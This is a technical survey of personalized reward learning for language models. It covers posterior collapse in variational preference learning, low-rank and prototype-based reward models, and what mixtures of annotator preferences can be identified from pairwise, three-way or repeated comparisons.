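VPL can fail through posterior collapse. The posterior, which q approximates, is what one should believe about z after seeing the choices. In a collapse, the encoder returns the prior for everyone and the decoder gives the same rewards whatever z is, so VPL becomes an ordinary single-reward model.

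This state is hard to leave because changing either network alone doesn't improve the objective. If the decoder ignores z, the best output for the encoder is the prior, which makes the KL penalty zero. If the encoder returns the prior, z is random noise, and the decoder works best by ignoring it. EM-DPO has a similar problem when its K models start out identical.

Scarce data can make collapse more likely. Suppose the encoder gives an annotator μ = 1 and s = 0.5 in one coordinate and leaves the others at the prior. With κ = 1, the penalty is 0.82. Suppose this position lets the decoder give probability 0.88 to the option the annotator favours, instead of 0.5. If the annotator does choose that option 88 per cent of the time, the average gain in log-probability is 0.33 per choice, and it takes three choices to outweigh the penalty. If the annotator chooses it only 60 per cent of the time and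 the decoder gives it probability 0.6, the average gain is 0.02 per choice, and it takes 41 choices.

*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives this explanation for federated learning, where each user's data stay on their own device. Each device, or client, has few comparisons, so the penalty outweighs the likelihood term.

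Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found collapse in ordinary, centralized VPL and traced it to two other causes. First, preferences over long texts are noisy and hard to compress, so z carries little useful information early in training and the decoder learns to predict choices without it. Second, the decoder already receives the whole prompt and response, which is enough to predict many choices.

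Their results fit these causes better than an excessive penalty. On UF-P-2 with Llama 3.2 3B, they tried three values of κ. VPL collapsed completely at the smallest, 3 × 10⁻⁷, but not at 3 × 10⁻⁶. Even at 3 × 10⁻⁶, a penalty of 0.82 in each of their 1,024 coordinates would add only 0.0025 to the loss after weighting by κ. A small penalty can still pull the encoder to the prior once the decoder has stopped using z, because nothing then opposes it.

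Kim and Kim also tested scarcity and found that collapse became less severe with less data. When they gave VPL two to four comparisons per user on UF-P-4 instead of up to eight, the share of coordinates that varied between users rose from zero to 31 per cent, although accuracy stayed at the level of a single reward model, 56.9 per cent. Part of the reason collapse didn't worsen may be that their formula averages the log-probability over a user's comparisons instead of adding it up, so having fewer comparisons doesn't give the penalty more influence. Scarce data makes collapse more likely when the likelihood term is a sum, as in Koo and colleagues' formula.

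### Swapping the answers

To diagnose collapse, Kim and Kim create an opposite for each annotator by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in all of that annotator's comparisons. A working encoder should encode the two differently. When VPL had learned the Pets preferences, the opposite's mean was close to −μ, where μ is the original annotator's mean, and the standard deviations were almost unchanged. In a collapsed run, the encoder gave both the same mean and standard deviations. A second test counts active units, the coordinates of μ whose variance across the evaluation data exceeds 0.005.

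Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL) changes VPL in three ways. First, a new term in the training loss penalizes the encoder unless swapping an annotator's answers makes the Gaussian's mean point in the opposite direction and keeps its standard deviation similar. Second, a sequence of invertible transformations turns the Gaussian into a more flexible distribution, which can have several peaks. Each transformation shifts and rescales z. The shift uses only the part of the encoder's output that changes sign when the answers are swapped, and the scale uses only the part that stays the same. Third, the decoder uses z to rescale and shift the response's embedding instead of appending z to it, as VPL does.

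The table gives accuracy in per cent at κ = 3 × 10⁻⁶, with the percentage of active units in brackets.

| Model and dataset | Single reward | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, two types | 62.3 | 62.4 (88) | 63.3 (93) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, four types | 57.1 | 57.0 (0) | 61.6 (82) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two types | 62.6 | 62.7 (91) | 63.7 (97) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, four types | 57.4 | 57.1 (0) | 62.2 (96) |

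With four types, SPL prevents collapse and improves accuracy by between four and five percentage points. With two types, VPL has many active units but is no more accurate than a single reward, so an encoder can respond to the annotator without learning anything that improves predictions. The single-reward model scores 62 per cent on two types in Kim and Kim's test but 50 per cent in Poddar and colleagues' test, which suggests that the two versions of the dataset differ. Poddar and colleagues removed pairs on which all users agreed, and Kim and Kim probably kept them.

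Most of the improvement depends on the transformations. With the 8B model and four types, the swap penalty alone left accuracy at 57.2 per cent, with no active units. The transformations alone raised accuracy to 59.1 per cent, and adding either the swap penalty or the new decoder brought it to about 62. When the researchers reversed a quarter of the preference labels, however, the smaller model needed all three components. SPL kept an accuracy of 61.4 per cent, but removing the new decoder lowered it to 58.1, and removing the swap penalty as well made it collapse. SPL takes hardly any more computing time than VPL.

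The simulated users were again pure types. The swap penalty itself makes no assumption about types, since anyone at any position has an opposite.

### Low-rank reward models

A low-rank reward model replaces the decoder with a weighted sum. It learns B reward functions that all annotators share, called the basis, and gives annotator i a weight on each:

r_i(x, y) = w_i1 R₁(x, y) + … + w_iB R_B(x, y)

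This is the linear reward β·ψ(x, y) again, except that the model learns the features instead of receiving them. The name comes from matrix algebra. Under this formula, a table of every annotator's reward for every response is the product of two much smaller tables, one with B weights per annotator and one with B scores per response, so its rank is at most B. One person's choices have to determine only her B weights, while everyone's choices help determine the basis.

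In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) start from an existing reward model that represents each response by 4,096 numbers. In their experiments, they keep that model fixed and learn a matrix that converts these numbers into B scores. They fit the matrix and each annotator's weights on those scores together, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under Bradley–Terry. When a new annotator arrives, they keep the matrix fixed and fit only her weights to her few answers.

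In LoRe, each person's weights on the basis rewards are non-negative and sum to one. Suppose the basis consists of type A's reward, with β = (2, 0) for brevity and caution, and type B's, with β = (0, 2). An annotator with weights (½, ½) then has β = (1, 1). She is the third annotator described at the beginning of this report, whom a model with only two types could not represent.

The earlier example of an annotator with β = (1.2, 0.8) shows how estimation here differs from EM. She picks the briefer, less cautious response 60 per cent of the time. If w is her weight on A, LoRe gives this choice probability σ(4w − 2), so a 60–40 split gives w = 0.60, her true weight.

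| Comparisons | Briefer response chosen | EM: probability of type A | LoRe: weight on A | Approximate standard error of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 12 | 0.9997 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 18 | 0.999994 | 0.60 | 0.09 |

With more data, EM assigns a higher probability to a type that describes the annotator badly, while LoRe estimates her position more precisely. With five comparisons, though, LoRe's estimate is too rough to tell whether she is at (1, 1) or near type A.

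LoRe's restriction on the weights excludes anyone whose preferences aren't a weighted average of the basis functions. With A and B as the basis, it can represent only people on the line between (2, 0) and (0, 2). It can't represent someone at (2, 2), who cares a great deal about both features; someone at (−2, 0), who likes long answers; or someone at (0.2, 0.2), who barely cares about either feature. The basis can adapt during training to cover more of the population, but this may take extra functions. In EM-DPO's personality experiment, P2 was the exact opposite of P1. A model with unrestricted weights could represent both with one function, using weights of 1 and −1, but LoRe needs two. LoRe can represent the opposite annotators that Kim and Kim invent only if their preferences are weighted averages of its basis functions.

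In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) drop the restriction with a method called PReF, in which the weights can be any real numbers. This makes the model more flexible but harder to fit, because the basis and the weights multiply each other, and training can settle on poor solutions. To get a good starting point, they put the answers in a table with a row for each annotator and a column for each comparison, then apply singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the low-rank table closest to a given one. They then adjust the basis and the weights to make the choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights. The penalty is needed partly because different pairs of basis and weights can give the same predictions.

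The penalty also matters for new annotators. If someone picks the briefer response five times out of five, unrestricted weights would fit her answers better the larger they grew, without limit. LoRe avoids this because w can't exceed 1, and PReF avoids it by pulling all weights towards zero. Zero weights mean indifference between any two responses, so PReF initially treats a newcomer as having no preferences, even on matters where nearly everyone agrees. For someone who has answered only one or two questions, a penalty that pulled her weights towards the average annotator's would make more sense.

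Once the basis is fixed, finding the weights is a logistic regression, which has a single best solution. PReF chooses each question to reduce the remaining uncertainty about the weights, a step EM-DPO doesn't have. Suppose an annotator has compared only responses that trade brevity against caution, with feature difference (1, −1). Her answers show which she cares about more, but not how much she cares about both together. PReF would next generate a pair that differs along (1, 1), in which one response is both briefer and more cautious.

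Shenfeld and colleagues report that 10 to 20 questions are enough to determine a user's weights. With simulated users, the personalized reward was better than a standard one after five answers. In a test with real people, responses adapted to each person beat GPT-4o's default responses 67 per cent of the time.

LoRe and PReF each produce one best estimate of a person's weights, whereas VPL produces a distribution. Variational reward factorization, proposed in April 2026, combines the two approaches by estimating a distribution within a low-rank model.

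A model can place every annotator at her own point without a separate language model for each. Poddar and colleagues train one policy that takes z as an input. Bose and colleagues propose training one language model per basis function and combining them according to a user's weights. Shenfeld and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and steer its responses as it generates them. These methods avoid the extra fine-tuning that Park and colleagues cited to justify clustering.

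### Does a low-rank model need a continuous population?

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on 2,000 simulated users, half of whom were included in training. Each user's reward is a weighted average of the scores from ten existing reward models, with non-negative weights that sum to one. This matches LoRe's own assumption, so the test favours LoRe. The researchers drew the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how even each user's weights are.

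At α = 0.001, nearly every user follows just one of the ten reward models, so the population is close to ten discrete types. After seeing nine answers from each user not seen in training, LoRe predicted 93.3 per cent of these users' choices, while a single reward model predicted 86.4 per cent and VPL 86.5. At α = 0.1, LoRe predicted 96.1 per cent, a single reward model 93.1 and VPL 92.8. Users' weights are still quite concentrated at α = 0.1, though Bose and colleagues call this population "near uniform". The expected sum of a user's squared weights is 0.55, compared with 1 for a user who follows only one reward model and 0.1 for a user who weights all ten equally.

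LoRe therefore had its largest advantage over a single reward in the population that most closely resembled a set of discrete types. In a low-rank model, a type is a point shared by many annotators, and learning the basis doesn't require knowing whether annotators form clusters. The experiment didn't compare LoRe with a type model, so it doesn't show that LoRe would beat one on such a population.

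### Mixtures of prototypes

Several methods combine types with a continuous space. The earliest discussed here is PAL, which Daiwei Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024. It learns K prototypes, each a point in the space where the model represents responses. Each annotator has non-negative weights on the prototypes that sum to one. In the simplest version, PAL-A, her ideal point is the weighted average of the prototypes, and the closer a response is to that point, the more she likes it. An annotator belongs to a single type if all her weight is on one prototype, and otherwise falls between types.

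An ideal point can represent a taste for a moderate amount of something. With a linear reward, an annotator who likes brevity always prefers the shorter response, but with an ideal point she can find a response too short. The mathematics is closer to a low-rank model than it looks. If e is the position of a response and a is the annotator's ideal point, the reward is

−‖e − a‖² = 2 a·e − ‖e‖² − ‖a‖²

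The last term is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect choices. The remaining terms are a weighted sum that depends on the annotator and a term, −‖e‖², that all annotators share. In a second version, PAL-B, the ideal point also depends on the prompt and the reward is a plain dot product. Bose and colleagues point out that this is a special case of their own formula.

They compared PAL with LoRe on human judgements of Reddit summaries, from the same collection Park and colleagues used. They trained on 20 annotators, using either 100 or 150 comparisons from each, and tested on new comparisons from these annotators and from 20 others, who had each supplied 50 answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over 20 random splits, with standard deviations between 1.0 and 1.5.

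| Method | Seen, 100 each | Unseen, 100 each | Seen, 150 each | Unseen, 150 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 60.0 | 60.0 | 63.2 | 64.3 |
| VPL | 63.6 | 62.1 | 63.4 | 62.7 |
| PAL | 64.1 | 64.9 | 64.4 | 63.8 |
| LoRe | 65.0 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.7 |

With 100 comparisons from each training annotator, PAL beat a single reward by about five points on unseen people, but with 150 it did slightly worse than the single reward. LoRe's lead on unseen people also shrank, from 6.2 points to 2.4. Some of personalization's advantage with fewer comparisons may therefore have come from making better use of limited data rather than from differences between people. These results date from April 2025, and Bose and colleagues ran PAL and VPL themselves as baselines for their own method, LoRe.

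Koo and colleagues start from a continuous space and add types to it. Their method, FedVPA-GP, is a federated version of VPL that uses prototypes to prevent posterior collapse. A central server collects each client's average position and sorts the clients into M groups of equal size with k-means. Each group has its own prototype, and the training loss includes the squared distance between a client's z and its group's prototype. Another term keeps the prototypes at right angles to each other. The method also replaces the standard normal prior with a weighted mixture of other clients' distributions, so training doesn't penalize a client for being far from zero if similar clients are there too.

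A simplified calculation shows what the pull towards prototypes does to an intermediate annotator. Suppose her own choices place her at z₀, and the cost of moving her is the squared distance from z₀. If the pull towards prototype p has strength k, the best compromise is

z = (z₀ + k p) / (1 + k)

An annotator stays where her choices put her if k = 0, and becomes a member of a type if k is very large. If z₀ is (1, 1), the prototype is type A at (2, 0) and k = 1, she ends up at (1.5, 0.5). This shift improves the estimated position of a true A whose few choices have put her at (1, 1) by accident, but it introduces an error for the third annotator.

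Koo and colleagues tested FedVPA-GP on comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. Half of the clients held only helpfulness comparisons and the other half only harmlessness comparisons, so they set M = 2 to match the two groups. GPT-4o judged the resulting models against an untuned baseline. With Gemma 2B and ten clients, FedVPA-GP won 73 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 96 per cent on harmlessness. Federated VPL without prototypes won 67 and 89 per cent, and federated DPO with one shared reward won 52 and 83 per cent.

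In a separate test with ten clients for training and ten held out, federated VPL's win rate on helpfulness fell from 56 per cent for the training clients to 49 per cent for the held-out ones. FedVPA-GP's win rate fell less, from 65 to 63 per cent.

It isn't clear what the method learned. Koo and colleagues attribute federated VPL's weaker results to posterior collapse, but a collapsed model should perform like one with a single reward, and federated VPL did much better than that. Either the collapse was partial or some of the gain had another source. In the printed formula for choices, z adds a term to the scores of the two options that doesn't depend on what the responses contain. For a fixed z, that term can favour the option listed first or the one listed second, but not helpful responses over harmless ones. During training, the method recomputes z from each labelled pair and then uses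 it to predict the label of the same pair, so z may just encode that label. The clear separation of the two groups in the space of z is therefore weak evidence that the encoder has learned people's tastes.

These methods form a range, which the table sets out by the positions each allows and the way a position produces a reward.

| Method | Positions an annotator can have | How the position gives a reward |
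|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO | One of K types, with uncertainty about which | The reward of that type |
| PAL | Any weighted average of K prototypes | Closeness to the averaged point (PAL-A) |
| LoRe | Any weighted average of B reward functions | The same average of their values |
| PReF | Any real weights on the shared reward functions | A weighted sum |
| FedVPA-GP | Any vector, with a pull towards M prototypes | An adjustment to a shared model's scores |
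| VPL | Any vector, with a pull towards the prior | A neural network |

A developer who thinks annotators' preferences fall between types can still use a short list of typical preferences. PAL and LoRe keep such a list and represent each person's preferences as a combination of its entries. EM-DPO's type probabilities don't represent such combinations.

All of these methods learn from choices labelled, or at least grouped, by annotator. P3L, proposed in October 2026, is instead designed to find directions of preference in data without annotator identities. Even if it finds the right directions, a developer still needs some of a person's answers to tell where that person lies along them.

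## What can be recovered from a few comparisons per annotator?

Most annotators make only a few comparisons. The January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each (Aiyer and Shao, 2026, *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*). Chidambaram and colleagues argue that assuming discrete annotator types helps identification when data are this limited. To test this claim, suppose that rewards are linear in known features, r = β·ψ, and that a person's answers are independent of one another once β is fixed.

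### One binary comparison from each annotator

Suppose a developer has one binary comparison from each of an unlimited number of people. Half of them have weights β and half have −β, so one half dislikes whatever the other half likes, equally strongly. A random annotator then prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

½ σ(β·Δψ) + ½ σ(−β·Δψ) = ½

for every pair, because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). The developer would see the same data if everyone tossed a coin. Chidambaram and colleagues use this example to prove that single binary comparisons don't identify the mixing distribution f. The population in it consists of two types, so assuming types isn't enough to rule the problem out.

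The same cancellation happens in part whenever some annotators are opposed. For any f, the probability is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = ½ + ½ ∫ [σ(β·Δψ) − ½] [f(β) − f(−β)] dβ

Only the difference f(β) − f(−β) affects the data. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators like brevity, with β = (2, 0), and 40 per cent like length, with β = (−2, 0). In another population, 20 per cent like brevity, with β = (2, 0), and 80 per cent are indifferent, with β = (0, 0). Both populations pick the briefer of two responses one unit apart 57.6 per cent of the time, and their choice rates match on every other pair too. The rates would also match if the 80 per cent instead had tastes that followed a normal distribution centred on zero. Even a developer who knew that there were exactly two types couldn't tell the first two populations apart.

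Types do make this failure less likely. Only annotators who are indifferent or whose opposites are also in the population can go undetected. If no type is indifferent or the exact opposite of another, the positive part of f(β) − f(−β) already accounts for every annotator, so none can be undetected. Single binary comparisons then identify the types and their shares, provided that the weights are bounded and the features vary in every direction. A smooth density over the whole space always includes some annotators near β and some near −β, so part of it cancels in this difference.

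A developer who assumes a normal distribution gets the same benefit. Write z for the reward difference β·Δψ and E for the average over annotators. For two similar responses, expanding σ gives

P = ½ + E[z]/4 − E[z³]/48 + …

The series has only odd powers, so the developer can recover the averages of z and z³ from the data, but not the average of z². If z is normal with mean μ and variance s², then E[z³] = μ³ + 3μs², and the developer can solve for s² unless the average taste μ is zero. A type model fails when types are opposed or indifferent. Both models achieve identification by restricting the shape of f, and assuming discrete types is only one way to restrict it.

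Preferences that nearly cancel are also a problem. If half the annotators have weights β and half have −0.9β, the first response in a pair where β·Δψ = 2 wins 51.1 per cent of the time. A developer would need about 15,000 comparisons of that pair for an 80 per cent chance of showing, at the 5 per cent significance level, that the win rate differs from 50 per cent. The normal model is also imprecise when μ is small, because the spread of tastes must be inferred from a small third-order term.

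Without known features, each type has a separate reward for every response. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, call these mixtures of Bradley–Terry models "notoriously difficult to analyze". Part of the difficulty is the number of unknowns. With n responses to a prompt, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities to observe, while K types have K(n − 1) unknown reward differences and K − 1 unknown shares. Two types therefore need at least five responses, and four types need at least nine. Even with enough responses, the types may not be recoverable, since two equally common types with exactly opposite rewards give a probability of ½ for every pair.

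*Position: Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment* (ICML 2026) makes the broader claim that when subgroups have conflicting preferences, pooled comparisons can't reveal the subgroups' sizes and preferences, whatever the sample size. In its simulation, two groups had opposing preferences over five attributes, and a single Bradley–Terry model fitted to everyone learned weights close to zero. The model's mean squared error was 0.008 on the pooled data but 0.06 to 0.07 within the groups. If these are errors in probability, its predictions for a group were typically off by about 25 percentage points. Making the groups more diverse raised the ratio of within-group error to pooled error from 1.08 to 4.32.

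The simulation supports only the narrower conclusion that a single reward can fit pooled data well and still describe both groups badly. It doesn't show that a two-type model would also fail. Such a model could in principle recover the groups unless they were exact opposites or one was indifferent. The paper also recommends that researchers report the make-up of their subgroups, the errors within each one, and how much the results change with the assumed mixture. This recommendation doesn't depend on the broader claim.

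### One choice among three responses

Asking annotators to pick the best of three responses can reveal opposing preferences that cancel out in pairwise comparisons. Suppose half the annotators have a brevity weight of 2 and half have −2, and they choose among responses with brevity 1, 0 and −1. Those who like brevity pick the briefest response 87 per cent of the time, the middle one 12 per cent and the longest 2 per cent. Those who like length do the reverse. The middle response therefore gets 12 per cent of all choices, whereas it would get a third if annotators chose at random.

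The expansion shows what has changed. If one response differs in reward by z from two others that are identical, annotators pick it with probability

P = 1/3 + 2E[z]/9 + E[z²]/27 + …

The squared term measures how strongly people feel in either direction, which single binary comparisons don't reveal. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, proved that choices of this kind identify f without any assumption about its shape. Earlier proofs needed some product characteristics to vary over a very wide range, but theirs needs only local variation. As Chidambaram and colleagues restate the theorem, it has four conditions:

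- The moments of f are finite and don't grow too fast. If m_l is the average of ‖β‖^l, the sum of m_l^(−1/l) over l = 1, 2, 3, … must be infinite. This is known as Carleman's condition.
- The responses' feature vectors vary over an open region that includes the point where all of them are zero.
- Annotators' weights are independent of the features of the responses they see.
- Each choice is among at least three responses.

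Normal, uniform and exponential distributions meet Carleman's condition, and so does any finite set of types. The theorem therefore supports using three-way choices with continuous models as much as with EM-DPO. The condition excludes the log-normal distribution, which some economists use for tastes that can't be negative.

The condition on features is harder to meet with language models. It requires responses whose features differ slightly in every possible direction. A developer might manage this for three features, such as relevance, informativeness and style, but no realistic collection of texts would come close to meeting it for thousands of learned features.

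Identification also doesn't guarantee a precise estimate. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) note in *The Sign Estimator* that the proof by Fox and colleagues doesn't provide a practical estimator. For methods that leave the shape of f unrestricted, errors typically shrink no faster than n^(−c/d), where n is the sample size, d is the number of features and c is a positive constant. With c = 1 and ten features, halving the error takes 1,024 times as much data.

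According to Aouad and colleagues, estimators for finite mixtures of types can avoid this dependence on d, but they typically require the types' weight vectors to be linearly independent, meaning no vector is a weighted sum of the others. In EM-DPO's personality experiment, P2 was −1 times P1, so the types violated this condition. The condition also rules out having more types than features.

### Several answers from each annotator

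A second binary answer from the same person also reveals opposed annotators. Suppose people with brevity weights of 2 and −2 each compare the same two responses twice, and the responses differ by one unit of brevity. They give the same answer both times in 79 per cent of cases, against 50 per cent for people who answer at random. More generally, the share of people who favour the first response in two different pairs depends on E[z₁z₂], the average product of their reward differences. By varying both pairs, a developer can recover all the even moments that single binary comparisons miss. Two varied binary comparisons per person can therefore identify f under conditions like those for three-way choices. The "necessity of ternary preferences" in the EM-DPO paper's subtitle applies to datasets with one answer per person.

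The pairs need to vary because repeating a single question is much less informative. Suppose every annotator answers the same question m times, and let p be a person's probability of answering "yes". The probability of a given sequence of answers with k yeses is the average of p^k (1 − p)^(m−k) over the population. The expression being averaged is a polynomial in p of degree m, so the data determine only the averages of p, p², …, p^m.

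Compare a population in which p is spread evenly from 0 to 1 with one made up of two equal types, at p = 0.211 and p = 0.789. In both, the averages of p, p² and p³ are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. If everyone answers three times, zero, one, two and three yeses are equally common in both populations, and no amount of data could tell them apart. The fourth answer reveals a difference:

| "Yes" answers out of four | p spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Two equal types |
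|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.194 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.222 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.200 | 0.222 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.194 |

The differences are small enough that a developer using a standard chi-squared test would need about 1,100 people, each answering four times, for an 80 per cent chance of telling these two populations apart.

The values 0.211 and 0.789 come from quadrature, which computes an integral as a weighted sum over a few points. Gauss showed how to choose K points and weights so that the sum is exact for every polynomial of degree up to 2K − 1. Since m answers to one question determine only averages of polynomials of degree up to m, K well-chosen types can exactly reproduce the data from any continuous population as long as m is no more than 2K − 1. Four types, the number used in EM-DPO's experiments, can therefore match the evenly spread population for up to seven answers.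 These types are at 0.069, 0.330, 0.670 and 0.931, with shares of about 17, 33, 33 and 17 per cent.

The same number, 2K − 1, is also the fewest answers that can identify K types from one question. There are K probabilities and K − 1 free shares to find, and each extra answer adds one moment. That many answers are enough because two different sets of K types can't have the same 2K − 1 moments. So when there are just enough answers to identify the types, for every continuous distribution there is still a set of K types that fits the data equally well, and the developer has to assume that the types exist in order to recover them.

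Asking different questions helps if the developer can relate them to each other. Suppose a new pair has the same feature differences as the old one, but twice as large, so each person's reward difference doubles. When asked about the old pair twice, members of both populations give the same answer both times in 66.7 per cent of cases. For the new pair, the figure is 87.5 per cent in the two-type population and 78.5 per cent in the evenly spread one. Two answers per person about the new pair can therefore distinguish the populations, which three answers about the old pair couldn't, but this assumes that rewards are linear in the features.

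If the developer can't relate the questions, identifying types takes more answers. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables*, studied K types answering m different yes-or-no questions, with no assumption about how a type's answers to one question relate to its answers to another. They proved that the data identify the types and their shares, for all but exceptional parameter values, if

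m ≥ 2⌈log₂ K⌉ + 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Two types need three questions and four types need five. One exception is a question that every type answers in the same way, since it can't help to separate them. The result requires many people to answer the same questions, whereas users of a chatbot mostly write their own. It also takes the existence of types as given, and psychometricians have found that a latent class model with enough classes can exactly match the answers predicted by the Rasch model, in which people differ along a continuum.

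With enough varied comparisons, a developer can estimate each person's β separately, without assuming anything about f. Chidambaram and colleagues show that a person's exact choice probabilities determine β if the feature differences between the pairs span all d dimensions. That takes at least d pairs, and more in practice, because a single choice gives only a rough estimate of a probability. They conclude that this approach would require too many answers from each person when there are many features. Low-rank models need fewer answers because they estimate only a few weights per person.

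Even with abundant data, a good fit with types is weak evidence that types exist. *The Geometry of Mixture Likelihoods* (Lindsay, 1983) shows that if f can take any shape and the annotators produce n distinct patterns of answers, then under mild conditions some set of at most n types fits as well as any continuous distribution could. This holds even when the population is continuous. The likelihood depends on f only through the probabilities that f gives to the n patterns. Each value of β corresponds to a point in n-dimensional space whose coordinates are these probabilities, and each f corresponds to a weighted average of such points. The best fit lies on the boundary of the set of these averages, and every point on that boundary is a weighted average of at most n of the original points.

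The economists Bajari, Fox and Ryan (2007), in *Linear Regression Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Nonparametric Distributions*, fix the preference weights of a set of types in advance and estimate only each type's share. The choice probabilities are then linear in the unknown shares, so constrained linear regression can estimate the shares. Adding more types lets the model approximate any distribution of tastes, and the method doesn't require anyone to actually belong to a type.

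### Restricting the distribution

When the total amount of data is limited, a model with fewer parameters is usually easier to estimate. The table compares four ways to describe how weights on d features vary across a population.

| Distribution of weights | Number of parameters | With d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Four types | 4d + 3 | 403 |
| Normal, with any correlations between weights | d + d(d + 1)/2 | 5,150 |
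| Normal, with independent weights | 2d | 200 |
| Normal, within a three-dimensional subspace | 4d − 3 | 397 |

In general, K types need Kd + K − 1 parameters, which are d weights for each type plus the shares. Four types have far fewer parameters than an unrestricted normal distribution but about twice as many as one with independent weights. Most of the saving over the unrestricted normal comes from confining the weights to a few dimensions, as the last row shows. Four points always lie in a three-dimensional subspace, and a normal distribution confined to such a subspace has almost the same number of parameters as the four types. Each of these restrictions could be wrong. For example, the weights would not be independent if people who like caveats also tend to like long answers.

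Low-rank reward models restrict tastes to a few dimensions, which they have to learn. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) studies when annotators' choices can teach a model the right dimensions, assuming that the developer knows who made each choice. The annotators must be diverse enough that their weight vectors span the reward directions that could change which response is best. If every annotator ignored caution, for example, the model couldn't learn from their choices how cautious a response is.

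When the condition holds, a learner that always acts on its current best estimate has bounded total regret, however long it runs. If it learns from a fixed dataset, the number of comparisons needed to bring its expected regret below ε grows with log(1/ε). When the condition fails, total regret grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds for a broad class of learners. These results also assume a finite set of users and a minimum gap between each user's best and second-best responses.

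A population of K types has at most K distinct weight vectors, so those vectors span at most K dimensions, however many people the population contains. The weight vectors of a continuous population can span more, although they span at most two if they all lie on a single line. Kang tested the theory on ten simulated users in a ten-dimensional model, and regret stopped accumulating after an early phase. The simulated users met the diversity condition, so the simulation doesn't show what happens when that condition fails.

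### Learning only the average reward

A developer who wants one model for everyone may need only the average reward. But Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons are not generally enough to determine which of two responses has the higher average. In an example from Aouad and colleagues, 70 per cent of people prefer X to Y by a reward difference of 1, and 30 per cent prefer Y to X by M. X wins at least 51 per cent of comparisons however large M is, but Y has the higher average reward once M exceeds 2.33. Once M is large, increasing it further barely changes how often Y wins, because σ flattens out.

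Aouad and colleagues also calculate that, when rewards are linear and feature differences follow a normal distribution, standard reward learning recovers a weighted average of everyone's β. Each person's weight is proportional to the average variance of their choices, p(1 − p), so people with strong preferences have the least influence. The variance is 0.25 on a pair where someone is undecided and 0.02 on one where they pick the same response 98 per cent of the time.

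DPO can be partly corrected for differences between annotators if we know which two answers came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues train a model on such pairs of answers to predict how often one person would favour the same response twice. If p is an annotator's probability of favouring that response, this prediction estimates the average of p², and subtracting the square of the average of p gives the variance of p across annotators. Dividing that variance by the squared slope of σ gives an approximate variance V for the reward difference. They then add ½σ″(h)V to the choice probability in DPO, where h is the language model's reward difference and σ″ is the second derivative of σ. No annotator has to judge the same pair of responses twice, because the model can learn from answers to different pairs.

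The approximation can be rough. If half the annotators have a reward difference of 2 and the other half have −2, the true variance is 4, but the formula gives 2.3. In the researchers' simulation with three annotator types, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise response, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average reward.

Collecting more labels per pair doesn't remove the difficulty for methods like DPO that train the language model directly. Shirali and colleagues suppose that one person of every type labels every pair. When all K types agree, the odds that they agree on y₂ rather than y₁ are exp(K × the average reward difference), so the average can be recovered exactly from unanimous labels. But the researchers prove that with more than three types, any training loss that is sure to find the best model given unlimited data must discard every pair on which the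 types disagree. If ten types were each equally likely to choose either response, only one pair in 512 would be kept.

In a test with Llama 3 8B and three simulated annotator types, training on unanimous labels raised agreement with the true average reward from 67.4 to 71.7 per cent for DPO and from 89.6 to 93.9 per cent for a reward model. The researchers redrew the three labels for each pair until they agreed, so these gains don't account for the discarded labels. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging them would use all the data, but it requires identifying the types first.

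Repeated answers can reveal the average reward without any assumption about types. Aiyer and Shao ask how many times each person must judge the same pair, on the same task, to rank chatbots by average reward. Two populations that share the first m moments of p can't be told apart from m answers per person, as with the even spread and the two types for m = 3. A reward difference is the log-odds of p, which isn't a polynomial, so the populations' average reward differences can still differ, even in sign. The possible gap shrinks exponentially as m grows, so the number of repetitions needed is proportional to log(1/ε), where ε is the smallest difference in average reward that matters.

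Reaching this limit takes some care. The obvious method estimates each person's reward difference by maximum likelihood, keeps it within the allowed range and averages the results. The limits on the range bias the estimates, so this method needs a number of repetitions proportional to 1/ε². One of the better methods uses the series

log[p / (1 − p)] = [p − (1 − p)] + [p² − (1 − p)²]/2 + [p³ − (1 − p)³]/3 + …

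If a person picks X in W of m comparisons, the method scores them H_W − H_(m−W), where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H₀ = 0. The expected score equals the sum of the first m terms of the series. Someone who picks X three times out of four scores 0.83, while the observed log-odds are 1.10. Someone who picks X all four times scores 2.08, while the observed log-odds are infinite. Aiyer and Shao bound the bias at 0.022 with ten repetitions and 0.0005 with twenty when reward differences never exceed 1.

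Another of their methods draws the number of repetitions at random for each person. In their simulations, it used an average of between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per person, although some people had to answer many more times. All of these methods assume that a person's repeated answers are independent, which is likely to be false when people remember their earlier answers.

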